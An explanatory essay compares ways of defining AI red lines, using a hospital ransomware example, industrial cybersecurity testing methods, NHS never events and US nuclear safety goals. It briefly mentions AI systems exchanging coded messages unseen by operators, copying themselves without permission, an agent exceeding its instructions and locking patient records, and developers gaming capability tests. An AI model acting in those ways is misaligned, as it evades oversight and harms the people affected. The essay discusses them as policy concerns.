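# Defining AI red lines by forbidden outcomes or by dangerous capabilities

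## Four things a red line can forbid

A red line in AI policy is a limit, stated in advance, that nobody may cross or that triggers a stated response when crossed. Governments, campaigners and AI companies use the term for different things. Some mean an event that must never happen, such as a cyberattack with mass casualties. Others mean an ability that, once a model has it, requires the developer to add strong safeguards or stop. Others want to forbid certain behaviour by AI systems, or certain uses of them by people.

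These meanings are easy to confuse. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met in London to discuss which AI risks nobody should ever permit. The meeting led to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026). Its proposed red lines include a ban on coded messages that AI systems could exchange without their operators noticing, which is a rule about what a system does. They also include a requirement that publicly available systems be unable to generate child sexual abuse material, which is a rule about what a system can do. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began in September 2025, groups red lines under two headings, unacceptable uses and unacceptable behaviours (Fast Company, 2025). A developer could obey one sort of rule and break another, so it helps to know where each falls on the path from a trained model to a harm.

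### From a trained model to a harm

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) divide that path into five stages. A developer builds a system with some ability (development). The system reaches users (diffusion). Somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm (use). The user achieves their first aim (initial harm), and wider damage follows (impact). In the paper's running example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write spear phishing messages, which are fraudulent messages tailored to particular people. The initial harm occurs when a message gets the criminal into the computers of, say, an arms manufacturer. The impact follows if a foreign state buys the stolen files and copies a weapon, and people die as a result.

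People can intervene at any step in the chain. The developer can leave an ability out of the model, or offer the model only through a controlled online service. The manufacturer can train its staff to spot fraudulent email, and can keep misleading documents on its servers so that a thief steals some false ones. Bernardi and colleagues concede that a real case has a huge number of steps, and that one could group them in other, equally valid ways. They also note that when people lose control of an AI system, there may be no user.

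An ability at the start of the chain does no damage by itself. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, stress that misuse often requires other things too: someone who has an AI-designed toxin on paper still needs the chemicals to make it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, go further and call abilities sources of risk rather than risks, since the outcome depends on the attackers and the defences they meet. This is a reason to draw the line late, but a line at the last link is crossed only when the harm occurs, while an earlier one leaves time to prevent it. Early limits also have a drawback. If a developer removes a model's knowledge of virology, a would-be bioterrorist loses some help, but so do students and scientists who work on disease.

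A capability threshold, at the first link, is a level of model ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. A line at the second link could, for instance, forbid anyone to publish a model's weights, the trained numbers that let others run the model themselves, but developers tend to treat limits on access as one of the safeguards that a capability threshold triggers. The rule at the third link depends on who acts. A use ban forbids something people do with an AI system, regardless of the system's abilities. A conduct rule forbids something the system itself does, such as copying itself without permission, regardless of what harm follows. A forbidden outcome, at the end of the chain, is an event that must never happen and that has to be specified in advance.

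A risk threshold covers the whole chain. It limits the likelihood and severity of harm together, for example as expected damage per year, so anyone who applies it has to estimate every link.

### One fear, written five ways

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In a hospital it can cut staff off from patient records and equipment. Bernardi and colleagues discuss a broader version of this fear, in which AI helps small groups such as terrorists to attack critical infrastructure, and damage to healthcare, energy or communications costs many lives. State hackers have already cut the power in Ukrainian cities without any AI. The worry is that AI would put such attacks within reach of people who have less reason than a state to fear retaliation. Narrowed to hospitals, and with wording that is only illustrative, the fear could become any of these rules:

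| Kind of line | The rule | Who must act | When | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden outcome | No AI-assisted ransomware attack may ever shut down a hospital's emergency care | Anyone able to break the chain: developers, hospitals, police | Before release, by testing models against the event; afterwards, by investigating it | Tests of how an attack could unfold; incident records that show what AI contributed |
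| Capability threshold | If a model can run a ransomware attack on a hospital-sized network without expert help, its developer must add safeguards or withhold it | The developer | During training and before release | Results of hacking tests |
| Conduct rule | An AI system must never lock or disable a computer without the owner's permission | The developer, and whoever operates the system | Whenever the system runs | Logs of the system's actions |
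| Use ban | Nobody may use an AI system to prepare or carry out a ransomware attack | Users, who must refrain; providers and police, who enforce | From the first attempt | Account records and seized devices |
| Risk threshold | No model may add more than a stated number of expected deaths a year from ransomware in hospitals | The developer or a regulator | Before release, and again as attackers and defences change | An estimate from attack records, tests and expert judgement |

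The forbidden outcome is the easiest of these to explain to the public and the hardest to act on on its own, because by the time anyone observes it, the patients have already suffered. To use it earlier, a developer needs threat scenarios that describe the steps by which an attacker or an AI system could cause the outcome. The developer can then test whether a model would help someone complete those steps. Even after an attack, there may be little evidence of AI's role. Jackson and colleagues report that the public systems for tracking software vulnerabilities typically do not record AI's part in an incident, even when other sources confirm it.

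With a capability threshold, the decision comes when few people outside the company have seen the model. The evidence is a set of tests, and the results depend on elicitation, meaning the effort, tools and computing power that testers use to bring out the model's full ability. A test score is also only an indicator, a measurable stand-in for a risk nobody can measure directly. Breaking into a practice network doesn't show that a model could extort a real hospital, where defenders may notice the intruder and backups may make the ransom pointless.

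A risk threshold takes such things into account if someone can quantify them. Jackson and colleagues describe a method that builds each scenario from how often attackers try, how likely they are to get through each step, and how much harm they do if they succeed. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals attempt 40 such attacks a year, that 5 percent of the attempts shut down emergency care, and that each success kills three people. The expected toll is 40 × 0.05 × 3, or 6 deaths a year. If access to a new model raises the success rate to 10 percent, the toll doubles to 12. The rise from 5 to 10 percent is the model's uplift, the amount by which access to it increases an actor's chance of causing harm. A limit of five additional expected deaths a year would forbid this model, which adds six, but a limit of ten would allow it. The decision therefore depends on whether anyone can defend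 the 10 percent estimate.

The same event can break some of these rules without breaking others. If a gang uses an old, weak model to polish phishing emails for an attack that closes an emergency department, it has broken the use ban and caused the forbidden outcome, but the model is well below the capability threshold. If a company trains a model that could run the whole attack but keeps it on locked servers, the model is over the capability threshold but nobody is hurt. If a hospital uses an AI agent to test its defences, and the agent exceeds its instructions and locks the patient records, the agent has broken the conduct rule even if staff restore everything within the hour. No human has broken the use ban in that case.

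### Why developers publish thresholds

Developers set out their own red lines in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies for managing catastrophic risk from their most capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these as typically made up of if-then commitments, under which the developer takes specified safety or security measures if a model reaches a predefined threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI published early versions in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. It says the frameworks exist because conventional risk management may not be adequate for dangers that have yet to emerge. With an if-then rule, a company can decide on costly safeguards in advance but postpone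 them until a model comes close to needing them.

The practice spread after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised the British and South Korean governments that it would publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that researches the safety of frontier models, called these thresholds "red lines" in the UK government's press release about the deal, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

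The signatories left open what a threshold should measure. A company may define one by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which the model will be used, or other relevant factors. It should take input from trusted actors, such as its home government where appropriate, stay in line with relevant international agreements, explain how it decided on its thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable risk. It should also be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. None of these requirements restricts what a threshold measures, so a company could keep its Seoul promise with a capability threshold, a risk threshold or a list of forbidden outcomes.

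By November 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them in that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Some of this is now law in California and New York. California's SB 53, adopted in September 2025, requires frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks. New York lawmakers amended the state's RAISE Act in March 2026 to align it with California's law, according to the professional association IAPP, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks and follow them, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a review of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, finds that the fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits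 and clarity about who decides.

Frameworks cover only the largest harms. The Frontier Model Forum reserves them for severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. SB 53 sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, according to Jackson and colleagues' summary. In the hospital example, an attack that closed one emergency department for a weekend would probably fall below both thresholds, though one that spread through a national health system might not.

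### The Frontier Model Forum's four types of threshold

In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum sorts thresholds by what they measure. Compute thresholds measure how much computation a developer uses to train a model. They are simple to understand and measure, and models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. But better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less computation, so a compute threshold can miss small, harmful models while sending many large, harmless ones to testers. The Forum would use compute thresholds as a first filter at most.

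Risk thresholds have the most direct link to what society cares about. Aviation regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, which they can do because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have neither advantage, and they would also have to agree with people outside the industry on how much expected harm is acceptable. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk and more closely tied to danger than compute, which is why capability thresholds have become the most common type. These thresholds can miss context, such as how people will use a system after release.

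The Forum's remaining type, the outcome-based threshold, combines a set of intolerable outcomes with threat scenarios that lead to them. The developer tests whether its model could uniquely enable one of those scenarios. Meta's framework is the Forum's example. The appeal is that many abilities serve both good and bad ends, and a developer need not treat one as dangerous until it would complete such a scenario. The developer still judges the model before anything has happened, so this threshold differs from a ban on the outcome itself.

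The Forum calls capability thresholds "an effective compromise". Jackson and colleagues object that a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" identifies the right concern but is too imprecise for an enforcer to apply consistently, and that capability tests alone don't show how likely or severe the harm would be. The typology also reflects a developer's point of view, since all four types help a company decide what to do about a model it is building. It includes neither use bans nor conduct rules.

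Anyone choosing between the kinds of line therefore has to consider three things besides ease of measurement. The first is whether outsiders can check the line or must trust a developer's tests of its own model. The second is whether someone can game it, for example by testing half-heartedly or by describing the forbidden event so narrowly that no attack qualifies. The third is whether it covers harms that its drafters did not foresee, perhaps because they were thinking about hospitals.

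## How security teams list events that must never happen and test against them

Some organisations that run power grids, pipelines and banks begin their security work with a short list of forbidden outcomes. Medicine and nuclear power have such lists too, but cybersecurity teams face an intelligent opponent, so they also work out how an attacker could cause each event, or they hire someone to try. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, designed one such method for operators of critical infrastructure. The Russian security firm Positive Technologies promotes another, in which hackers attack the company itself.

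### Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering

Idaho National Laboratory began work on Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE) in 2016. Oberhaus (2025), in *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*, recounts that the laboratory's researchers had spent years closing weaknesses in energy systems before concluding that nobody could patch them all. They wanted a physical backstop instead. In its first outline of the method, the laboratory told companies to accept that an advanced attacker who singles them out will get in. Routine precautions, or "cyber hygiene", only keep out attackers who have no particular target in mind. Engineers who use CCE therefore assume a break-in and ask what the intruder could do next.

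*CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) and its companion volumes set out four phases. In the first, a team of engineers and security staff ranks the possible consequences of an attack. The team assumes that the attacker has every password, can reach the equipment in person, understands how it works and can afford any tool. It then decides how much damage would be intolerable to the company and which systems to examine. It might look for outages on the company's transmission network that would cost more than a million dollars to repair. The team then lists events that would do that much damage, drawing on past accidents, natural disasters and known attacks, and removes any that a hacker could not cause.

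The team scores each remaining event on six criteria, giving 0, 1, 3 or 5 points for no, low, medium or high severity. Each criterion has a weight, usually from 1 to 3, that reflects the company's priorities. The event's severity score is its weighted total as a percentage of the highest possible total.

The worked example is a real accident at a power plant that was just coming into service. A power interruption knocked out the control system, and neither the auxiliary oil pump nor the emergency pump started. The steam turbine lost all its lubricating oil as it slowed down, which wrecked its bearings and damaged the rotor. Repairs cost $12 million and the owner lost another $30 million in income. No hacker caused this, but the team scored it as something a hacker might do:

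| Criterion | Weight | What would earn the top score of 5 | Turbine's score | Weighted points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area affected | 3 | More than 1,500 megawatts of customer demand cut off | 1 | 3 |
| Duration | 3 | Five days or more before service returns, or over a month of lost supply | 5 | 15 |
| Attack breadth | 3 | Many parts of the system hit, with no known date for recovery | 3 | 9 |
| System integrity | 2 | The owner can restore the system but can't be confident in it | 3 | 6 |
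| Safety | 2 | A definite risk that may include loss of life | 1 | 2 |
| Cost | 1 | A liquidity crisis and possible bankruptcy | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 38 out of 70 |

The severity score is 38 ÷ 70, or 54 percent. The area score is low because the utility could supply its customers in other ways, and the duration score is high because the team believed the outage had lasted more than a month. If the team knows too little to score a criterion, it can drop that criterion and recalculate. Without attack breadth, the turbine gets 29 points out of 55, or 53 percent.

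These weights reflect a utility's concerns. If the accident had killed a worker, its safety score would have risen from 1 to 5, but its total would have risen only from 38 to 46 out of 70, or 66 percent. An event that killed people and disrupted nothing else would score 10, or 14 percent. Freeman and colleagues encourage companies to change the weights, but even if safety had a weight of 3, such an event would reach only 20 percent. The safety criterion also leaves out harm that follows from a long outage. Anyone using the procedure to rank AI catastrophes would first have to decide whose losses count. In CCE, that decision belongs to the company's executives, who review the ranked list and must commit time and money before the team continues.

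In the second phase, the team maps what the worst events depend on. It starts with the component that an attacker would have to affect and works backwards through controllers, software, manuals, suppliers and staff. Some of this information is public. If a company advertises for someone with experience of Siemens controllers, an attacker can guess what equipment it has. The finished map would be very useful to a saboteur, so the team needs a plan to protect it before collecting anything.

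In the third phase, the team develops attack scenarios. For each one, it works out how the intruder would reach the target, what they would do there and in what order, and what would trigger the damage. It also lists the attacker's "critical needs", the information, equipment, software and access without which the attack would fail. Freeman and colleagues compare the many possible routes to branches that meet at the trunk of a tree, so a defender who guards the point where they meet blocks most of them. In one recent project, according to Oberhaus, the laboratory and a large gas company asked how a hacker could reduce the flow of gas enough to affect power stations. They analysed thousands of miles of pipeline and narrowed the danger to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices.

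Engineers then try to make the event impossible. Suppose a computer controls the pump that fills a storage tank, and an overflow would be a catastrophe. The engineers can add a separate float switch that physically cuts the pump's power when the liquid rises too high. Then even a hacker who controls every computer on the site can't make the tank overflow by hacking alone. Freeman and colleagues call such a device a protection. Where a protection is impossible or undesirable, the team turns to mitigations, which help the company detect, respond to or recover from an attack.

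By July 2025 the laboratory had carried out more than 35 training and security projects with utilities and defence sites, and had licensed the method to 11 companies. Federal funding since 2018 had passed $40 million. Oberhaus, writing for the laboratory, says the first trial, with the utility Florida Power and Light, succeeded and changed how the company ran its digital systems. This is evidence that a large operator found the method useful, but it doesn't show how many attacks CCE has prevented.

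### Dale Peterson's objections

Dale Peterson, who interviews industrial security specialists on his show *Unsolicited Response*, liked much of CCE but was disappointed when its full details appeared in a book in 2021. For more than two years, its promoters had told operators that a skilled attacker would get in whatever they did. Peterson argued that, if so, the likelihood of a successful attack is 100 percent, so further security controls are pointless and all the effort should go into reducing the consequences. Yet CCE includes a long and fairly traditional search for weaknesses and attack paths, and it can end with traditional controls. Peterson also rejected the premise, because he thinks defenders can make a successful attack unlikely, though never impossible.

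Peterson also complained that a project takes six to twelve months and needs a team from the laboratory as well as the operator's own people. He thought this suited government bodies, the most critical private operators and organisations new to the subject. For a company that already has good controls, he suggested a much shorter process in which the company identifies the high-consequence events that a cyberattack could cause, then finds a way to reduce the consequences. That might mean arranging an alternative supply, speeding up recovery or requiring a person to approve a dangerous step.

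Peterson gave part of the reply himself when he accepted that such important clients would have found fault with a method that ignored half of the risk equation. Freeman and colleagues also rank the remedies. Their team looks for a protection first, and turns to detection and recovery when no protection is available. But a case they describe supports Peterson on likelihood. Months before hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in December 2015, one power company there noticed an intruder in its office network and took action. It failed to remove the intruder's access, but the trouble it caused the intruder may have spared it from the attack. None of the companies that lost power had noticed anything. Assuming that attackers will get in helps teams choose which events to study, but it's a poor way to predict whether attackers will succeed.

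### Non-tolerable events and the hackers who try to cause them

Positive Technologies calls the result of a cyberattack a "non-tolerable event" if it stops an organisation from reaching its main goals or seriously disrupts its core work. Its Russian-language guide, *Что такое недопустимые события* ("What are non-tolerable events?"), lists examples such as a halted production line, hackers replacing television content to cause unrest, and the loss of state registers. Executives name a few events for their own company and say how much damage would be unacceptable. They agree with the testers in advance on what will count as proof.

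The testers then attack the company's real network. They look for the target systems, where the event would happen, and the key systems they must control to get there, such as an administrator's account or an accountant's computer. They stop one step before the event. To show that they could steal money, for example, they might get the access needed to make a payment but not make one.

Positive Technologies' *Business in the crosshairs* covers 45 security projects from the second half of 2020 and the first half of 2021. In some of them, clients each listed about six events that must never happen, and the testers confirmed that 71 percent of these events were feasible. The share was 87 percent in industry and energy and 62 percent in banks, although the testers could have disrupted service at every bank. The firm estimates that an attacker would need no more than a month to cause one of these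 events. At one company, the testers showed within two days of entering the network that they could steal the personal data of millions of users.

These numbers come from a vendor that has an interest in alarming results because it sells security tests and products. They also cover only companies that chose to pay for a test. The United States sanctioned the firm in April 2021. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russia with Sweeping New Sanctions Authority* (2021) lists Russia's security service, the FSB, among the firm's clients and accuses the firm of hosting conventions where the FSB and military intelligence recruit. The firm called the accusations "groundless", according to Vumetric's *Russian infosec firm Positive Technologies trying to stay positive after US sanctions* (2021). The sanctions don't affect whether the 71 percent figure is correct, but they generally forbid Americans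 to do business with the firm, which makes independent checks harder.

Positive Technologies has publicly tried the method on itself. In November 2022 it invited hackers to steal money from its accounts. In February 2024 it offered 60 million roubles, then worth more than $650,000, to the first person who could either steal its money or put malicious code into its products (Positive Technologies, *World's largest bug bounty*).

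Malicious code that reached customers would do real harm, so the rules specify a safe substitute. A hacker has to place a harmlessly altered version of the software on one of the firm's update servers and supply a screenshot to prove that others could download it. The firm says its internal controls would stop a malicious update from reaching customers. Hackers who get only part of the way can earn smaller rewards of $3,300 to $5,500 for breaking into the network and keeping a foothold there, and $33,000 to $55,000 for inserting code into a public release while it is in storage or testing. Hackers had already tried this attack in November 2023, on a replica of the firm's development systems, and failed.

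The bounty's page, Positive Technologies' *Positive dream hunting* (2022), lists 2,357 participants and still offers the full 60 million roubles. A win would have proved that the event was possible, but the unclaimed prize is weaker evidence that it is impossible. A foreign intelligence agency with a way in would have little reason to reveal it for the money, and some of the participants may only have accepted the rules. Some defences can be tested directly, as when an engineer fills a tank to check its float switch, so Alexey Novikov, who heads the firm's security centre, went too far in calling such a bounty "the only way" for managers to test whether their defences work.

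### Later results

Findings from 2025 are similar, though their source isn't very independent of Positive Technologies. The Cybertests project, supported by the Cyberus fund, had hackers attack 74 Russian companies over three months. In 60 percent of cases, they got far enough to show that they could halt operations, according to www1.ru's *Two-thirds of Russian companies found vulnerable to hacking* (2025). Two-thirds of the attacks took less than a day and needed no great skill. Hackers succeeded against 83 percent of trading companies but only 25 percent of financial ones, although the sample for each industry was small. The project also runs prize programmes for named companies, including a bank, a life insurer and a dialysis clinic, listed on the *Кибериспытание* page of Standoff 365, Positive Technologies' own bounty platform.

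The platform sells the format as "cyber stress testing", and at least 108 companies have signed up, according to Standoff 365's *Cyber Stress Testing*. Vyatkina, an analyst at Positive Technologies, reports in *Standoff Bug Bounty platform* that hackers submitted 95 reports through these programmes in 2025. Of those, 61 percent described flaws of high or critical severity, compared with 32 percent of accepted reports on the whole platform. Companies paid out more than $546,000, or roughly $5,700 a report. So naming an event seems to direct hackers towards more serious problems. But a company that is easy to break into learns little from an expensive test of its worst case, and Vyatkina recommends the format only for companies that have run an ordinary bounty for at least six months and fixed the weaknesses in their outer defences.

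Vyatkina surveyed about 30 companies with bounty programmes of any kind on the platform. Before they started, 56 percent had feared unpredictable costs and a third had feared unethical behaviour by the hackers. Only 12 percent said they had run into the difficulties they feared, but a survey of current customers will tend to miss those who gave up. Standoff 365 warns hackers that usually only the first person to cause the event in a stress test gets paid. In Vyatkina's survey of about 100 hackers, 54 percent gave low pay as a reason to decline or leave a programme, so a winner-takes-all prize may attract fewer serious attempts than its size suggests. The partial rewards in Positive Technologies' own bounty are a sensible response to this problem.

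Russian academics have also taken up the idea. In *Current Tasks in Identifying Invalid Events in Critical Information Infrastructure*, Evdokimova and Mikryukov (2024) attribute the term to Positive Technologies and note that Russian law doesn't use it. They find that the firm's steps correspond to the state regulator's method for assessing threats, which starts from "negative consequences" such as stolen funds or damage to the environment. They also propose a scheme for classifying the events. It is still an open question whether companies that keep such lists suffer fewer disasters.

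### Why the tests give clear answers

Both methods depend on a system with a defined boundary. A gas company can list its compressor stations, and a bank can identify which computers can send payments. CCE lets a team exclude anything the company doesn't control, such as its water supply, as long as the team records the exclusion. Without a boundary, the team would never finish its map, and testers who failed to cause an event could not say which parts of the system they had tested.

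The system also needs an owner to decide how much loss is too much, authorize test attacks on the live network and pay for repairs. In a company, the same executives can do all three. They have reason to be honest about what would ruin them, and they know who has to act if the testers succeed.

Finally, the testers need a safe way to show that the event could happen. They can stop one step short, use a harmless substitute or attack a replica, but none of these fully proves that it could. The last step might have failed, or the replica might have been easier to attack than the original. Stopping just before a bank transfer leaves little doubt, because an intruder who has gained the permissions to make payments can presumably make one.

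One successful attack proves that the event is possible, but even under these conditions, a failed attack proves only that these people couldn't cause it in the time they had. To rule an event out, a company needs something like the float switch, which works however clever the attacker is.

### Models in systems that their developers don't own

A hospital that fears ransomware could use either method today. Its managers know which systems emergency care depends on, and they can hire testers who stop before locking any records and arrange to keep treating patients when the network is down. In CCE's terms, an AI model that helps write the ransomware is one of the attacker's critical needs, which the hospital should note but can't do much about.

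The model's developer has the opposite problem, since it controls that one critical need and little else. If it excluded the systems it doesn't own, as CCE allows, it would exclude nearly every place where a model with millions of users could contribute to a disaster. It can't install a float switch in another company's factory, and it has no authority to decide how long a hospital may close. Nobody could give it permission to run test attacks on every hospital that a criminal might choose. If it has published the model's weights, it can't withdraw the model either.

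If testers reach a bank's payment system, the bank has to fix the weakness whatever tools they used. An AI developer has the harder task of also working out how much the model helped, because an attack that succeeds with a model might have succeeded without it. In 2020 and 2021, before general-purpose models could carry out such attacks, Positive Technologies' testers could have caused 71 percent of their clients' worst events. The developer therefore has to measure the model's uplift, and the result is an estimate instead of a yes or no.

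Simulation works better for some harms than for others. A developer can replicate a hospital network, much as Positive Technologies replicated its own development systems, and have a model attack it. Success wouldn't prove that the attack would work on a real hospital. Stopping a test one step before a biological attack would mean that somebody held a finished weapon, so testers have to stop much earlier and infer the rest.

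All the conditions hold in some narrower cases. A developer's own computers are a bounded system with a known owner, so it could name the theft of a model's weights as a forbidden event, put a worthless file of the same size on the same servers and pay anyone who gets it out. A bank that lets an AI agent handle payments could forbid any transfer above a set amount without human approval, enforce the limit with a control that the agent can't alter, and pay testers to get round it. For a mass-casualty attack somewhere in the world, a developer can still work from the event to the scenarios and then to the choke points, as Meta does in part, but it can only test uplift at the end.

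## What such lists have achieved in medicine, nuclear power and banking

Hospitals, nuclear plants and banks have a fuller public record than the companies that use the cybersecurity methods. England's National Health Service (NHS) has listed forbidden events since 2009 and publishes how often they happen. Since 1986, US nuclear regulators have worked from a limit on deaths. British banks must now decide how long each important service can fail before the harm becomes intolerable.

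### Never events in English hospitals

An American patient advocacy group, the National Quality Forum, first used the term "never event" in 2002, for 27 serious incidents that it wanted hospitals to report. England's first list, in 2009, had eight types of incident. By 2014 it had 25, and *Developing a preliminary 'never event' list for general practice using consensus-building methods* raised the concern that a longer list would dilute attention to rare and serious incidents. The current list has 15, including surgery on the wrong body part, objects left inside a patient, and falls from poorly restricted windows.

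An incident belongs on the NHS's list of "never events" only if it is "wholly preventable", because national guidance provides strong barriers that every hospital should have in place. It must be capable of causing serious harm or death, but it counts even if the patient is unhurt. *Never events* (2021), a report by the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, which investigated safety failures in the NHS, describes how the rules changed. Incidents originally had to be only "largely preventable", until the NHS tightened the definition in 2015. The government promised in 2010 to penalise hospitals through their contracts, but the NHS later dropped the penalties because they reinforced the perception of a blame culture.

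Anyone who calls something a never event is therefore claiming that it must not happen and that hospitals already know how to stop it. HSIB doubted the second claim. Its ten investigations covered seven of the 15 types of never event, and those seven made up more than 96 percent of the never events in 2018/19. It found barriers that were "neither strong nor systemic".

NHS England (2024), the body that runs the service, then graded the barriers against every type on the list. The best barrier removes the hazard. The next best replaces it with something less dangerous, or redesigns equipment to make the mistake difficult, as with a syringe connector that fits only the right kind of line. Checklists, training and reminders rank lower because they work only if busy people follow them every time, and NHS England does not count them as strong. The table applies this grading to HSIB's provisional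 figures for 2018/19, NHS England's final figures for 2022/23 (*Never Events*) and its provisional figures for 2025/26 (NHS England, 2026). Each year runs from April to March.

| Never event | Strong barrier? | 2018/19 | 2022/23 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery at the wrong site | No | 207 | 178 | 166 |
| Object left in the patient | No | 104 | 100 | 121 |
| Wrong implant | No | 63 | 43 | 50 |
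| Misplaced feeding tube | No | 29 | 32 | 16 |
| Patient who needs oxygen connected to air | Yes | 50 | 8 | 1 |
| All other types | Varies | 43 | 40 | 49 |
| Total | | 496 | 401 | 403 |

Other recent totals are similar. Morrish Solicitors' *Provisional summary of Never Events* gives a provisional count of 370 Never Events for 2023/24, and The Independent's *New data lifts lid on extent of NHS surgical mistakes* reports over 400 for 2024/25. NHS England (2026) lists 93 for April to June 2026.

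The total fell by 93 between 2018/19 and 2025/26, and the air supply mistake accounts for 49 of that. Part of the fall in wrong-site surgery came from a change of definition, which has excluded pulling out the wrong tooth since April 2021. NHS England's *Never Events policy and framework* explains that this was excluded because patients' teeth vary so much in number and position that no available barrier could prevent every mistake.

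### Removing the hazard and reminding the staff

The air supply mistake became rare because hospitals got rid of the equipment that made it possible. After a first national safety alert in 2016, the NHS told hospitals to buy devices that don't need piped air from a flowmeter, discard almost all their air flowmeters and cap the outlets they no longer required. The mistake had been happening 50 times a year. These measures haven't eliminated it, as two patients were connected to air between April and June 2026.

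Much effort has also gone into preventing surgical mistakes, mostly through checks. One example is the nerve block, an injection that numbs part of the body before surgery. Staff confirm the correct side when they sign the patient in, but the injection often comes later. A 2011 campaign called for the anaesthetist and an assistant to stop and check again just before the needle went in. HSIB found that the campaign had limited effect because hospitals applied it in different ways. A 2022 revision added a physical step, in which the assistant hands over the equipment only at the moment of the check. Hospitals reported 41 blocks at the wrong site in 2022/23 and 38 in 2025/26. Over the same period, the number of swabs left behind after childbirth and similar procedures stayed at 32.

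NHS England's *Appendix* to the consultation document gives some reasons checklists fail. Staff work under time pressure, some of them alone, and they get distracted or hand over to colleagues halfway through. Hospitals rated outstanding had trouble following the national surgical standards, as did poorly rated ones.

By NHS England's grading, 392 of the 403 never events in 2025/26 were of types with no strong barrier. That doesn't prove that strong barriers work, since the types that have them, such as falls from windows, may always have been rarer than surgical mistakes. The air supply case is better evidence, because the incident was on the list throughout and became rare as the flowmeters disappeared. NHS England credits the order to remove them more than the listing. The list may still have helped indirectly, because some people in NHS England's focus groups said they used never events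 to win funding for safer equipment.

The number of never events at a hospital is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. *Never Events occur at random*, in Clinical Services Journal, reports on a study in the journal *Anaesthesia* that found 742 surgical never events at 158 hospital trusts over three years. Almost every trust had about as many as would be expected by chance, which is one or two a year for an average-sized hospital. If a hospital averages 1.5 a year and the events are independent, it will have none in about 22 percent of years and four or more in about 7 percent, even if its safety stays the same. Only 7 percent of the events in the study caused severe harm, and almost half caused little or none.

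In February 2024 NHS England asked the public and the health service what to do with the list. Its consultation document contrasted roughly 400 never events a year with about 2.4 million reported safety incidents of all kinds, and noted that some never events happen although the staff did everything asked of them. The responses, set out in NHS England's *Detailed findings from the 2024 consultation on the Never Events framework*, were:

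| Option | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the list as it is | 70 | 8% |
| Abolish it | 152 | 18% |
| Keep only events with strong barriers | 224 | 26% |
| Replace it with a system that doesn't require events to be wholly preventable | 418 | 48% |

Keeping only the events with strong barriers would have made the definition accurate. It would also have removed wrong-site surgery, which most people would expect to top any such list, and left events that accounted for 11 cases in 2025/26. By the time of the consultation, HSIB's successor had come to favour abolishing the list, arguing that even an engineered barrier may not prevent every case.

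NHS England published the outcome in September 2025. According to its *Never Events framework*, 66 percent of respondents thought the system was not fit for purpose, and the replacement should focus on learning and the incidents that matter most to patients. NHS England planned to spend about six months exploring alternatives. The old list stays in force in the meantime, and the figures released in July 2026 still used it. Aidan Fowler, the national director of patient safety, wrote in NHS England's *Evolving our approach to patient safety* that the approach had "made intuitive sense" in 2009 but had not consistently achieved its purpose.

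### A limit on deaths that nobody can count

Serious nuclear accidents are too rare for regulators to learn from a yearly count. After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission came under pressure to say how safe a plant had to be. In 1986 it issued a policy statement that set safety goals relative to other risks. For people living within a mile of a plant, the average risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

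These limits come to about 5 in 10 million a year for prompt deaths and 2 in a million a year for cancer, at the American death rates that the commission's staff used. If 100,000 people lived within ten miles of a plant, the cancer limit would allow one extra death among them every five years, during which about 1,000 of them would die of cancer anyway. No health survey could detect that difference. Prompt deaths would be obvious, but only after a disaster had happened.

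The commission therefore also set limits on the state of the reactor. One is that damage to the core should occur no more than about once in 10,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. The other is that a large early release, in which a great deal of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can leave, should occur no more than about once in 100,000. In a 2007 report, NUREG-1860, the commission's staff showed how these limits connect to the original goals, using pessimistic assumptions about how deadly each accident would be:

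| | Prompt death | Fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Large early release | Core damage |
| Yearly frequency at the limit | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that it kills a given person nearby | 3% | 0.4% |
| Resulting yearly risk | 3 in 10 million | 4 in 10 million |
| Risk that the goal allows | 5 in 10 million | 20 in 10 million |

A plant that stays within both engineering limits should therefore meet both health goals, with some margin. Engineers can estimate the frequency of core damage because they have records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail. They work out which combinations of failures would leave the core without cooling, then add up the probabilities.

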